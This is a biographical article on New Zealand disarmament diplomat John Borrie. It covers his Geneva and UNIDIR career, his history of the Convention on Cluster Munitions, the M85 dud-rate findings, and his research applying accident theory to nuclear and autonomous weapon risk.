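# John Borrie: New Zealand diplomat and disarmament researcher

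## Career from New Zealand's disarmament mission to the United Nations

John Borrie is a New Zealand diplomat and researcher who works on disarmament. He has worked for New Zealand's government, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's member profile, *John Borrie*, lists his current post as Special Adviser on Disarmament at New Zealand's foreign ministry.

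People read Borrie mainly for his history of the treaty that banned cluster munitions (bombs, shells and rockets that scatter many small explosives over an area) and for later studies that apply research on industrial accidents to nuclear and autonomous weapons. In that history, *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie (2009) calls himself a "relative insider" to a decade of the talks he describes. That position gives his work much of its value but also makes it harder to judge.

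### Geneva, 1999 to 2002

Little is public about his early career. A profile on the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Chatham House* page lists an honours degree from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The next date in the profile is 1999, when he took up a disarmament post at New Zealand's mission to the UN in Geneva. Most biographies call the post Deputy Head of Mission for Disarmament. He may have worked on disarmament earlier, since according to a note to an October 2006 article he had followed the biological weapons talks for "almost a decade", which would mean he began in about 1997.

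Borrie worked under Clive Pearson, New Zealand's first Disarmament Ambassador, who arrived in 1997 and went home in 2002. Borrie's tribute to him, *In memory of Clive Pearson* (Disarmament Insight, 2007), is the best available account of the mission's work. When Pearson arrived, the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva, had just finished a treaty banning nuclear tests, and many diplomats expected it to move on to the materials for making bombs. Ten years later, its members still had not agreed on a programme of work.

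The mission was more active elsewhere. At the 2000 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty on nuclear weapons, Pearson chaired the body on nuclear disarmament and brokered a list of 13 steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. He had also helped to found the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that pressed for such steps. In 2000 and 2001 he took part in an informal group that prepared for a UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms.

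Borrie credits these results to Pearson and does not mention his own part. He describes the trade he was learning, in which speeches, agreements and the cables reporting on them all depend on exact wording.

Outside the field of conventional weapons, the negotiation from these years that Borrie has analysed in most detail is the failed attempt to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention bans germ weapons but contains no means of checking that its members comply, and the Soviet Union and South Africa both ran secret programmes while belonging to it. In 1994 the members set up a group to draft a binding protocol for checking compliance. At one stage the draft ran to more than 300 pages, with thousands of brackets around disputed passages. The group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, put forward a compromise text in March 2001, but the United States rejected it in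 July. On the last day of the review conference that December, the American official John Bolton demanded, without warning his allies, that the group's mandate end. The members suspended the conference for a year and then settled for annual meetings on topics such as national legislation and disease surveillance.

In *The Limits of Modest Progress*, Borrie (2006) blames both the United States and the other members for the draft's failure. He holds that American negotiators helped to weaken the checks in the draft and then rejected it as too weak. He argues that the other members could have carried on without the United States but did not, because many of them doubted the worth of a system that left out the large American biotechnology industry, and because hard-line developing countries that had always resisted inspections were happy to have a scapegoat. Borrie writes as a former Western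 negotiator and presents these views as his own, not UNIDIR's. His larger complaint is that the members then confined themselves to what the United States would accept, which kept the process alive but left its hardest problems, such as how to investigate an alleged violation, largely unaddressed.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the setting for much of his later work, has the same difficulty. The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty whose working rules are in separate protocols, each covering a kind of weapon or hazard. It had 90 members by mid-2003. Members hold a review conference about every five years, where they decide what to take up next, and groups of government experts then discuss those topics or draft texts.

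They take these decisions by consensus, which in diplomatic usage means that no state objects, even if some are not in favour. A single determined government can therefore keep a subject off the agenda, narrow the mandate for talks, or hold out at the end until the others weaken the text.

A serious argument for working this way is that the states with the largest arsenals belong to the CCW, so a rule they accept will bind the armies most likely to use the weapon in question. Dutch diplomats reasoned like this when they took the lead on explosive remnants of war, the unexploded or abandoned munitions that endanger people after the fighting ends. They wanted the major military powers to take part because those powers produced most of the remnants.

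A recent example supported the argument against. In 1996 the CCW's members revised their protocol on mines, but it still allowed armies to keep anti-personnel mines. In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, Borrie (2012) attributes this to governments that wanted to restrain possible enemies while keeping the weapon themselves. A group of mostly small and medium-sized states then went outside the CCW and negotiated a complete ban, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. China, India, Pakistan and Russia stayed away from the final negotiations, and the United States took part but did not join the treaty. States therefore had to choose between a weak rule that included the major powers and a strong one that did not. Borrie returns to this choice repeatedly in his later arguments.

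From 1999, Borrie represented New Zealand at a series of lunches where diplomats from countries such as Austria, Mexico, Norway and South Africa discussed how to return the CCW to humanitarian ends. The main topics they considered for this were explosive remnants of war and mines other than anti-personnel mines. The ICRC took up explosive remnants at a meeting of experts in Nyon, near Geneva, in September 2000, and proposed a new protocol that December. A year later, the review conference created a group of experts on the subject. Its mandate included the design of munitions and the adequacy of existing law, but only as they related to what happens after a conflict. The major possessors of cluster munitions would not have accepted talks on where and how armies may fire them.

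### The ICRC's Mines-Arms Unit

Borrie next worked for the ICRC, which had proposed the protocol. None of his published biographies gives dates for this job, but they place it between his New Zealand post, which ended in 2002, and UNIDIR, which he joined in 2004.

The ICRC, a humanitarian organisation in Geneva, promotes international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought. Its Mines-Arms Unit, headed by Peter Herby, was part of the Legal Division, as shown in the byline of Herby (2003), in *Biotechnology, Weapons and War*. Lawyers in this tradition ask whether a weapon strikes civilians and soldiers alike, or injures soldiers more cruelly than any military purpose requires. Arms control diplomats more often start from the balance of forces between states.

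The unit worked on biological weapons as well as explosive remnants of war. On 25 September 2002 the ICRC launched an appeal to governments, scientists and industry, and its *Report on "Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity"* lists the failure of the compliance protocol as one of the reasons. An ICRC leaflet, which names the Mines-Arms Unit as the contact for the appeal, calls for independent review of risky research, codes of conduct, and supervision of people with access to sensitive technologies. In *ICRC targets biological weapons*, the journalist Roy Probert reports that Herby told him the aim was "to reframe the debate" to include humanitarian law and public health as well as arms control. The modest programme that the Biological Weapons Convention's members adopted that November included some of the same items, such as codes of conduct.

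Nothing published confirms that Borrie played a central part in this, although he knew the failed protocol well and reframing a weapons debate later became the core of his doctorate. No signed writing by him from his ICRC years appears to be public. The ICRC's author page, *John Borrie*, lists one article, from issue 883 of the organisation's journal, and a note in that article already describes him as a fellow of UNIDIR.

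### The 2003 survey of explosive remnants of war

In 2003 Landmine Action, a British campaigning charity, published Borrie's global survey of explosive remnants of war, his main known work from that year. It is unclear whether he wrote it before or after leaving the ICRC. He writes in his thesis that he also took part in a side meeting in Dublin that April, where representatives of ten non-governmental organisations decided to form a coalition on explosive remnants and cluster munitions. He does not say in what capacity he took part.

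Landmine Action released the survey on 26 June 2003, the day before the CCW's experts finished a two-week session on the draft protocol. The Acronym Institute's *Lethal War Debris In Iraq Forms Grim Backdrop To UN Discussions* (2003) reports that explosive remnants threatened people in at least 92 countries, 57 of which had seen new casualties between January 2001 and the end of June 2002. Sub-Saharan Africa was the worst affected region, with 24 countries and territories, followed by Europe and Central Asia with 23. Many of these places had been at peace for a decade or more. Men between 18 and 40 ran the greatest risk, because they hit munitions while farming or deliberately moved them to clear land. Children picked them up out of curiosity or to sell as scrap metal.

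Landmine Action called it the first report to assess the problem worldwide. The published summary does not explain how Borrie gathered the information or what made a country count as affected, so it is hard to judge how reliable the figure of 92 is. The figure also counts a country with a few leftover shells the same as one where whole districts are too dangerous to farm. Patricia Lewis, then director of UNIDIR, welcomed the survey as "a beginning" and said much more research was needed, which seems about right. Landmine Action and two partner groups produced a second survey for 2003–2004, *Explosive remnants of war and mines other than anti-personnel mines*. Richard Moyes, Markus Nitschke and Thomas Nash coordinated it, and New Zealand's foreign ministry helped pay for it.

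The biographical note in *Unacceptable Harm* says only that Borrie's survey "fed into" the negotiations. The timing supports this, as does his later observation that government experts in the CCW often knew very little about life among unexploded munitions. But the June session ended without an agreed text, and no account attributes any clause of the final protocol, or any delegation's change of mind, to the survey.

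The CCW's members adopted Protocol V on 28 November 2003. It contains general duties to clear explosive remnants, share the information that clearance teams need and warn civilians. Its provisions are only voluntary for ground that was already contaminated when it took effect, and it has no specific rules on cluster munitions. China and Pakistan had objected to the cost of making submunitions more reliable, while Russia and the United States maintained that armies should simply follow existing law better. According to Borrie, the consensus practice gave these states the advantage. The Dutch coordinators still managed to get a treaty by separating the clean-up after a war from measures to prevent the debris, but the later talks on prevention failed. Protocol V therefore gives some support to the view that the CCW's method works, despite the omissions Borrie describes.

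### UNIDIR

Borrie joined UNIDIR in 2004, according to a biography from Chatham House, the London policy institute. UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations that has worked from Geneva since 1980, with money from governments and foundations. It does research for negotiators but does not negotiate. Its standard disclaimer makes authors alone responsible for the views in their signed work, so a book by Borrie with the UN's name on the cover is not a statement of UN policy. He did sometimes speak for the institute, and a UN record of Borrie (2019) lists him as UNIDIR's speaker in the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 31 October 2019.

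His job titles are confusing because many of the profiles are undated. In 2006 he was leading a project on how to make disarmament negotiations work better, and by 2009 he had led a second one, on the cluster munitions talks. The ICRC's journal later describes him as a Senior Fellow who had led a project on explosive weapons. *John Borrie*, a profile by the scholar Joseph Camilleri on his website, calls Borrie a "senior researcher and policy advisor" working on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. It mentions Borrie's doctorate, so it dates from 2012 or later.

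The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's profile of Borrie gives his title as "chief of research" and mentions his doctorate. It describes work on nuclear weapons, drones and autonomous weapons but doesn't mention him leading a programme. The Chatham House biography and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *John Borrie* both describe him as research coordinator and head of the programme on weapons of mass destruction and other strategic weapons. He was probably chief of research first, in the years after 2012, though the title may just be another name for the coordinator's job.

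Borrie received a PhD from the University of Bradford in 2012, in mid-career. His thesis, supervised by the peace researcher Paul Rogers, examined why more than 100 states agreed in 2008 to ban cluster munitions despite opposition from the most powerful states. The ban is hard to explain with theories of international relations that attribute treaties to the distribution of military and economic power among states with fairly settled interests. Borrie leans towards constructivism, which holds that ideas and shared norms can change what a government takes its interests to be. He concludes that evidence collected by campaigners and other outsiders changed how officials saw the weapon, but that the campaigners' influence had limits.

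For his thesis, he drew on nearly 90 interviews, his own notes and recordings, and about 60 leaked American diplomatic cables. Because he had taken part in some of the events, he checked his memory against documents and other people's accounts. He left open some questions that the evidence could not settle, such as exactly what led the British prime minister to accept the ban. The thesis deals with a single case, and he does not present it as a formula for predicting others.

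Alongside his UNIDIR work, he was an associate fellow of Chatham House's International Security Programme, though the profiles do not give the dates. Patricia Lewis, who had welcomed his survey in 2003, became Chatham House's research director for international security.

The year he left UNIDIR is also not public. The last firmly dated record of him there is the committee speech of October 2019. The Chatham House biography, which describes him as in charge of the programme, appears beside a colleague's entry that refers to August 2020 as a future date. UNIDIR's *James Revill* now lists Revill as head of the weapons of mass destruction programme. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) shows that Borrie delivered New Zealand's statement at that year's review conference.

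## The cluster munitions history "Unacceptable Harm"

By 2006 Borrie was leading a UNIDIR project called "Disarmament as Humanitarian Action: Making Multilateral Negotiations Work", and its ideas recur in his later history of the cluster munitions ban. He and his colleagues held that negotiators should judge a weapon first by the harm it does to people, and then by its military or diplomatic value. They also argued that talks go better when more kinds of people take part. Arms control meetings usually bring together diplomats, officers and a few technical experts, who tend to share assumptions. People who clear munitions, or who have lost limbs to them, can correct claims that the others would let pass. Borrie writes that this variety had practical benefits in the cluster munitions talks, but also brought more scrutiny and confrontation than some diplomats were used to.

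In late 2006 Borrie co-founded Disarmament Insight, a joint initiative of UNIDIR and the Geneva Forum, to present such perspectives to working negotiators. Two years later it gathered about 35 diplomats, officials, campaigners and researchers in the Swiss village of Glion to discuss which lessons from the bans on landmines and cluster munitions might apply elsewhere.

The cluster munitions talks do not test the idea in isolation, because they also differed from the CCW in having no consensus rule and in going ahead without their main opponents. Borrie was also partly assessing his own theory, since he believes the history vindicates some of the project's ideas.

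### How Borrie wrote the book

Norway, which had started the negotiations, paid for the research. Borrie says its officials wanted independent findings. As in his later thesis, he relied on his own notes and recordings and on some 90 interviews with survivors, bomb disposal experts, soldiers, campaigners, diplomats and others. In October 2008 he visited southern Lebanon to see the clearance work. He finished the book in May 2009, a year after the treaty was agreed, on what he calls a "feverish schedule". He warns that it almost certainly contains mistakes.

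Borrie is especially wary of his own memory. He was shocked to find that some of his recollections were "skewed or just plain wrong" when he compared them with transcripts and documents. Several interviewees would speak only anonymously, so readers can't check everything he quotes.

His closeness to one side is harder to correct for. Borrie writes that the governments steering the talks, including that of New Zealand, his former employer, sometimes used him as a sounding board, and that campaigners let him sit in on their strategy discussions. He includes some material that doesn't flatter his friends, such as a long quarrel among the campaigners over whether to demand a ban on all cluster munitions. Still, he is probably a better guide to what the treaty's supporters were thinking than to why other governments stayed away.

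### From the 1974 proposal to the Oslo Declaration

Borrie traces the ban to the American use of cluster bombs in Indochina. In early 1974 Sweden and six other countries, including Norway, Mexico and Egypt, proposed at a Geneva conference on the laws of war to prohibit cluster warheads whose bomblets throw out many small fragments. They argued that such weapons cover too large an area to spare civilians, and that the many small wounds cause more suffering than the weapons' military value can justify. Few other states supported them, and the proposal failed. These countries objected to the effects of exploding bomblets, but the main objection to cluster munitions later became the bomblets that fail to explode.

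The subject then made little headway for three decades, and from 1980 the CCW's consensus practice allowed the major possessors to block progress. In Borrie's account, the war in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 changed this. Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon on a massive scale in the last days of a 34-day conflict with Hezbollah, which also fired some at Israel. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) cites estimates from the clearance centre in southern Lebanon that about four million submunitions landed there and a quarter of them failed, leaving perhaps a million duds.

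The CCW held its review conference that November. About 30 countries called for action on cluster munitions, but the members agreed only to further expert discussions. On 17 November Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that he would hold a conference of his own.

In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments meeting in Oslo endorsed a declaration promising to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Japan, Poland and Romania did not. The treaty would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", but the governments had not settled which ones those were. In his letter of invitation, Støre had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause such harm. The Norwegians left "those" out of the declaration, so the phrase could be read as covering every cluster munition. Germany wanted to add a definition at once, but the Norwegian organisers kept the wording, which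 Borrie calls "masterfully ambiguous", because any definition would have driven away either the states that owned modern cluster munitions or the states that wanted a complete ban.

Seven states (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru) steered what soon became known as the Oslo process. They worked closely with the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of about 300 civil society organisations. Borrie (2008) reports in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* that attendance rose to 68 states at the next conference, in Lima, and to 138 in Vienna that December. Many of the newcomers were developing countries, some with submunitions in their own soil, and some newcomers did not belong to the CCW. On 30 May 2008, in Dublin, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

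### The definition and Article 21

The convention bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of cluster munitions, and requires its members to clear contaminated land and help victims. It defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. The definition excludes munitions that release smoke or flares, those built only for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects.

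One further exception covers weapons that meet five conditions. They must carry fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and engage a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself. This exception mattered to Germany, which had been moving towards advanced weapons that aim at individual targets. Slađan Vučković, a Serbian army deminer who lost both arms to an American submunition and campaigned for the treaty, told Borrie that he had wanted no exceptions but that this was "maybe the best that we could get".

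Vučković was also unhappy with how the treaty handled interoperability, the ability of its members to fight alongside allies that have not joined. The United States stayed out of the talks but lobbied its allies hard on this point. A British officer in a joint headquarters, for example, might help plan an operation in which American aircraft dropped cluster bombs, and a strict ban on helping anyone use the weapon could make that officer a criminal.

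Article 21 allows members and their personnel to take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when they alone control the choice of munitions. They must also tell such allies about their treaty obligations and do their best to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Negotiators settled this question almost last, and the Cluster Munition Coalition sharply criticised the outcome. Borrie treats it as a concession needed to bring in American allies. The concession was substantial, because it lets a government renounce cluster munitions and still benefit when an ally fires them, but without it several NATO members might well not have joined.

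### The burden of proof and the M85

Borrie explains the treaty mainly by arguing that the Oslo process shifted the burden of proof. In the CCW, governments that possessed cluster munitions called them legitimate and indispensable, and critics had to show otherwise. Borrie dismisses much of the governments' case as "cosy, circular and un-testable arguments". In the Oslo process, a state that wanted to keep a particular weapon increasingly had to show that the weapon would not cause unacceptable harm to civilians.

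The drafting helped bring this about. The text that the steering group took to Vienna in December 2007 dropped the words "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" from the definition. It defined cluster munitions broadly and left three spaces open for exclusions, so a government that wanted to exempt its weapon had to argue for including it in one of them. Borrie recounts how Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired this part of the talks, ended the meeting with two of the spaces filled by submunitions that contain no explosive. This left one space for all the weapons that France, Britain, Switzerland and others hoped to exempt.

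The argument centred on the M85, an Israeli submunition that weighs 292 grams and looks a little like a large battery with a ribbon on top. Older submunitions have only an impact fuse. The M85 also has a self-destruct mechanism, meant to set it off about 15 seconds after arming if the impact fuse fails. Makers and users claimed a failure rate below 1%, and some governments proposed banning only submunitions that lacked self-destruct mechanisms or failed more often than a fixed percentage.

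King and colleagues checked the claim in southern Lebanon. At one site, near the village of Aytarun, they concluded that three artillery shells, each holding 49 M85s, had opened normally and scattered 147 submunitions. A 1% failure rate would have left one or two duds, but search teams and the Lebanese army had found 17, a rate of 11.5%. The rate was 12.2% at a second site and at least 9.6% at a third. Across the three sites, 42 of at most 392 submunitions were duds, or nearly 11%. At the makers' claimed rate, there would have been about four.

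They could explain much of the gap. The self-destruct mechanism works only if the submunition has fully armed, and it uses the same detonator as the impact fuse. A bent part or a torn ribbon can therefore disable both. Tests also usually take place on hard ground, where the impact fuse nearly always works, so the self-destruct mechanism is rarely tested.

Three sites are a small sample, and King and colleagues acknowledge that the clearance centre knew only of places where someone had already found duds. Strikes that left none would not have entered the study, which probably raised the average. But a weapon that failed 1% of the time would almost never leave 17 duds from three shells. King and colleagues also left out shells that had failed to open properly, and counting those at the third site would have raised its rate from 12.2% to 25%. Grethe Østern, one of the co-authors, was a leading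 campaigner for the ban, and Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study. But her co-authors were a former British bomb disposal officer and the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment, and Norway had M85s in its stockpile.

The British army had already fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, assuming that 0.74%, or about 760, would fail. A Norwegian expert who worked there remembered seeing two to four duds per shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total.

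The M85 fails all five conditions of the exception in the treaty's final definition. The treaty sets no maximum failure rate, so governments cannot defend a weapon with better test results. France had a comparable submunition with a self-destruct mechanism and took it out of service when it signed the treaty.

Governments that wanted to keep such weapons could fairly reply that every munition produces duds, and that an army without cluster munitions may fire many more ordinary shells. Østern's *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities* answers the first point by calculating that, at a failure rate of 5%, 500 ordinary bombs leave 25 unexploded items and 500 cluster bombs leave 5,050. The second point depends on how many ordinary bombs would do the same military job, which the Norwegian defence research establishment studied separately (FFI 2007).

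### Rival explanations

Borrie's argument about a shift in the burden of proof works best for explaining why Britain, France and others lost the newer submunitions they wanted to keep. The shift is less necessary to explain the ban on submunitions without self-destruct mechanisms, which states may simply no longer have needed. Østern (2025), in *M85 study revisited*, recalls that by November 2006 no state was really working to defend them, so a weaker treaty could probably have banned them too.

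Another possible explanation for the strong ban is the change in who attended. The Oslo process left out China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, which had the most to lose, and brought in dozens of countries with no cluster munitions. Since the process had no consensus rule, the majority for a strong ban may have come more from this change in membership than from governments changing their minds. Borrie documents the change in attendance and describes how western European governments had expected to steer the process but found that they could not. He would reasonably count the newcomers as part of the wider range of perspectives he favours, but this makes it hard to separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of the new membership. The CCW's own talks, which included the big possessors, ended in 2011 without any agreement on cluster munitions.

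Chance also played a part. The Lebanon war came months before one of the CCW's five-yearly review conferences, and Norway happened to have a coalition government that had pledged to act on cluster munitions, while Sweden's election in September 2006 brought in a government less willing to lead. On the last morning in Oslo, campaigners still feared that Britain, France, Germany and others would refuse to endorse the declaration, and British ministers were consulting each other until the final hours. Borrie calls the enterprise a calculated risk, and his account doesn't suggest that anyone could repeat it by following the same steps.

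### Whether stigma has restrained states outside the treaty

In 2009 Borrie wrote that an end to the use of cluster munitions "seems well on the way to being realized", though he expected several of the largest possessors to stay outside the treaty for some time. Use could end under those conditions only if the weapon became so disreputable that even governments outside the treaty avoided it. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, his main precedent, had encouraged such hopes.

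No member has been confirmed to have used, made or transferred cluster munitions since joining the treaty, according to Mines Action Canada's (2026) summary of that year's *Cluster Munition Monitor*, the campaigners' annual survey. Forty-two members have destroyed stockpiles containing 179 million submunitions. Investigators have not yet established who used cluster munitions in Mali, a member, in May 2026. Mine Action Review considers that use by Mali's army or its Russian partners would violate the treaty.

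The forecast has held up poorly outside the treaty. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, including 927 in Ukraine. That was the second-highest yearly total the Monitor has recorded (Humanity & Inclusion, 2026). The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of almost 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions (Handicap International, 2026). Israel, which announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, has resumed production under an American contract signed in September 2025.

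Thailand is perhaps the most awkward case for the argument from stigma, because its support for the treaty at the UN evidently did not stop it from using cluster munitions. It used them against Cambodia in 2011. In 2021, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, it voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty. In 2025 it used them against Cambodia again, as a military spokesman confirmed.

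Article 36's *Preventing human suffering from cluster bombs*, written five years after the treaty took effect, presents a counterargument from the treaty's supporters by asking readers to imagine how much more use of cluster munitions there would have been without it. Nobody can measure that, but Britain had used the weapons in Kosovo and Iraq and is now bound not to. The treaty's effect on its members therefore has some value, even if many of them never had cluster munitions.

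Lithuania left the convention on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so, citing national security. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. In its notice of withdrawal, Lithuania pointed to improved safety and self-destruct mechanisms, the same argument that the M85 study had answered in 2007. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, reissued it in September 2025. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) rejects the idea that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat, and adds that even that rate would have left about 40,000 duds in Lebanon. Raymond Johansen, who had helped to run the Oslo conference as Støre's deputy, signed the notice.

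More countries have decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all gave notice in 2025 because they feared Russia. Their decisions show that a government can choose to bear the stigma when it thinks its survival is at risk, which supporters of both treaties had hoped would not happen. But only Lithuania had ever joined the cluster munitions treaty, so the departures are not proof that other members of that treaty will follow.

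By September 2026 no other member had left the cluster munitions treaty, and Vanuatu had joined, bringing the total to 112. The members held their third review conference that month in Vientiane, Laos. American aircraft dropped around 270 million submunitions on the country between 1964 and 1973, and Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026) puts the number that failed to explode at about 80 million. A Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) said the conference condemned any use by anyone. The members also agreed on a new five-year plan. CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports that it goes further than the previous plan on climate and the environment, for example in how members survey and clear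 land. Members can clear land and help survivors even if the states now using the weapon don't take part, but cuts in foreign aid have already reduced both kinds of work.

### Explosive weapons in populated areas

Borrie wanted to apply the lessons of the Oslo process more widely. In the preface to his history, he suggested that governments could examine how explosive weapons as a whole affect civilians, including ordinary shells, rockets and aircraft bombs. He later led a UNIDIR project on the subject, and in 2011 he and Maya Brehm, the lawyer who had assisted him with the book, published an article on it in the ICRC's journal.

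Armies can replace cluster munitions, which are only one type of weapon, but no army will give up explosive weapons altogether, so the argument has to be about where they use them. A shell that is lawful and fairly accurate in open country can kill dozens of people in a crowded street, and a large bomb can cut off a hospital's water and power. The burden of proof from the cluster munitions debate still applies to some extent. A commander who wants to fire heavy artillery into a town could be asked to show beforehand that the blast and fragments will not reach the people living around the target.

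In November 2022, again in Dublin, more than 80 states endorsed a political declaration on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas. They promised to restrict or refrain from this use, "as appropriate", when it might be expected to harm civilians. The United States endorsed the declaration, although it had rejected the cluster munitions treaty. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapon.

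## Research on accidents in nuclear and autonomous weapons

From about 2014, Borrie worked at UNIDIR on how to assess claims about nuclear weapon safety. No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, so researchers can't test these claims against field evidence, as bomb disposal teams could with the M85 by counting duds on the ground. Borrie used studies of accidents in power stations, aircraft and other hazardous technologies. He applied the same research to autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched.

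### Normal accidents and high reliability

The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out the main theory Borrie relies on in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow calls a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that the operators do not expect or cannot see. He calls it tightly coupled if there is no slack between the parts, so that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since most problems there can wait a few days.

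Parts fail all the time in any large system. Perrow argues that in a complex and tightly coupled one, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. He calls the result a "normal" or system accident, because it comes from the structure of the system and no single failure explains it. At Three Mile Island, the operators disbelieved some instruments that contradicted what they thought the plant could do. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one brings new interactions.

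The opposing view, high reliability theory, is based on organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres. Its proponents credit constant training, leaders who put safety first, backup equipment, and junior staff with the authority to react to surprises. Other organisations can copy these practices. Perrow's theory offers less practical guidance and is hard to refute. It predicts that an accident will happen but not when, so another decade without one is not evidence against it.

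High reliability theory is hard to apply to nuclear weapons because good organisations learn from frequent practice and small mistakes. Air traffic controllers get this practice by guiding real aircraft every day, but no missile crew has ever fought a nuclear war.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to prevent accidents. Sagan still found many close calls, and found that their organisation had the features that Perrow associated with accidents. He concluded that anyone who thinks governments can manage nuclear weapons safely for ever should have to prove it, and should not rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

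### Borrie's writing on nuclear risk

Borrie (2014) presented this argument in *A Limit to Safety* at a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. Supporters of nuclear deterrence reason that governments take every precaution because a nuclear explosion would be so terrible, and they note that none has occurred in a populated area since 1945. Borrie answers with a story that the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb adapted from Bertrand Russell, in which a turkey grows more confident of its owner's kindness with each day's feeding until it is killed on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving.

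He also argues that a nuclear force cannot put safety above everything else. It must be ready to fire within minutes on a genuine order and never fire without one, and measures that help with one aim tend to hinder the other. In the 1970s the US Air Force resisted extra safety devices for its warheads because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

Borrie gives some alarming examples. In 1961 a B-52 bomber released two four-megaton bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One began its detonation sequence, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safety system had failed. In 1980 a technician in Arkansas dropped a tool down a missile silo, piercing the missile's skin and causing a fuel leak. The missile later exploded, but its warhead did not detonate. Borrie thinks we can have little confidence in a weapon with only one working switch left, and he is surely right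 about Goldsboro at least, though a high reliability theorist could reply that the last barrier held both times.

The paper is less convincing as support for Perrow's theory. Borrie reproduces a Chatham House list of 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when nuclear weapons came close to use. Only three began with a fault or mistake in a warning system. Most of the others came from escalating conflicts, poor communication or misread events, such as the Russian alarm over a research rocket in 1995. These cases show that people and organisations are fallible, which is Borrie's broader point, but few are system accidents.

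Like Sagan, Borrie wants the burden of proof to shift to the governments that keep nuclear weapons, much as it did in the cluster munitions talks. He acknowledges that this had not happened in the two decades since Sagan's book. It is also unclear what a nuclear-armed state could offer as proof. If Perrow is right, no state could show that its arsenal will stay safe indefinitely, so demanding proof would amount to arguing for disarmament.

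Risk also depends on how much harm an explosion would do. *An illusion of safety* (Borrie and Caughley, 2014) examined the challenges that a nuclear detonation would pose for the UN's humanitarian relief system. Tim Caughley was New Zealand's disarmament ambassador from 2002 to 2006.

Borrie and Caughley returned to the probability of a nuclear explosion in *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (Borrie, Caughley and Wan 2017), which collects proposals for reducing it. Governments could exchange more data about their forces, store warheads apart from missiles, or give up plans to launch on a warning alone. Several of these steps would give leaders more time to find out whether an alarm is false, which in Perrow's terms loosens the coupling. The editors admit that the proposals will not suit every country. Pakistan, for instance, relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's stronger conventional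 forces and is unlikely to lower their readiness without assurances from India.

They also held that the risk can't fall below a certain "floor" while the weapons exist, so better procedures are worth having but cannot replace disarmament. They hoped that supporters and opponents of deterrence could at least agree on the procedures.

Borrie's last confirmed study in this series, *Cold war lessons for automation in nuclear weapon systems* (2019), is a chapter in a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It describes how early on 3 June 1980 American commanders told the president's national security adviser that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. Minutes later they raised the number to 2,200. The adviser was preparing to tell the president when a third call reported a false alarm. The cause was a failed computer chip costing less than a dollar.

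In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile plumes.

The Soviet Union nevertheless went on to automate more of its command system. From 1985, Dead Hand could check for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the leadership. If it found both, it passed the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. Accounts of how it worked differ. Soviet planners apparently thought it would make leaders less likely to fire in haste, since retaliation was assured. Borrie worries that officers drilled to follow a checklist may be little more than parts of the system.

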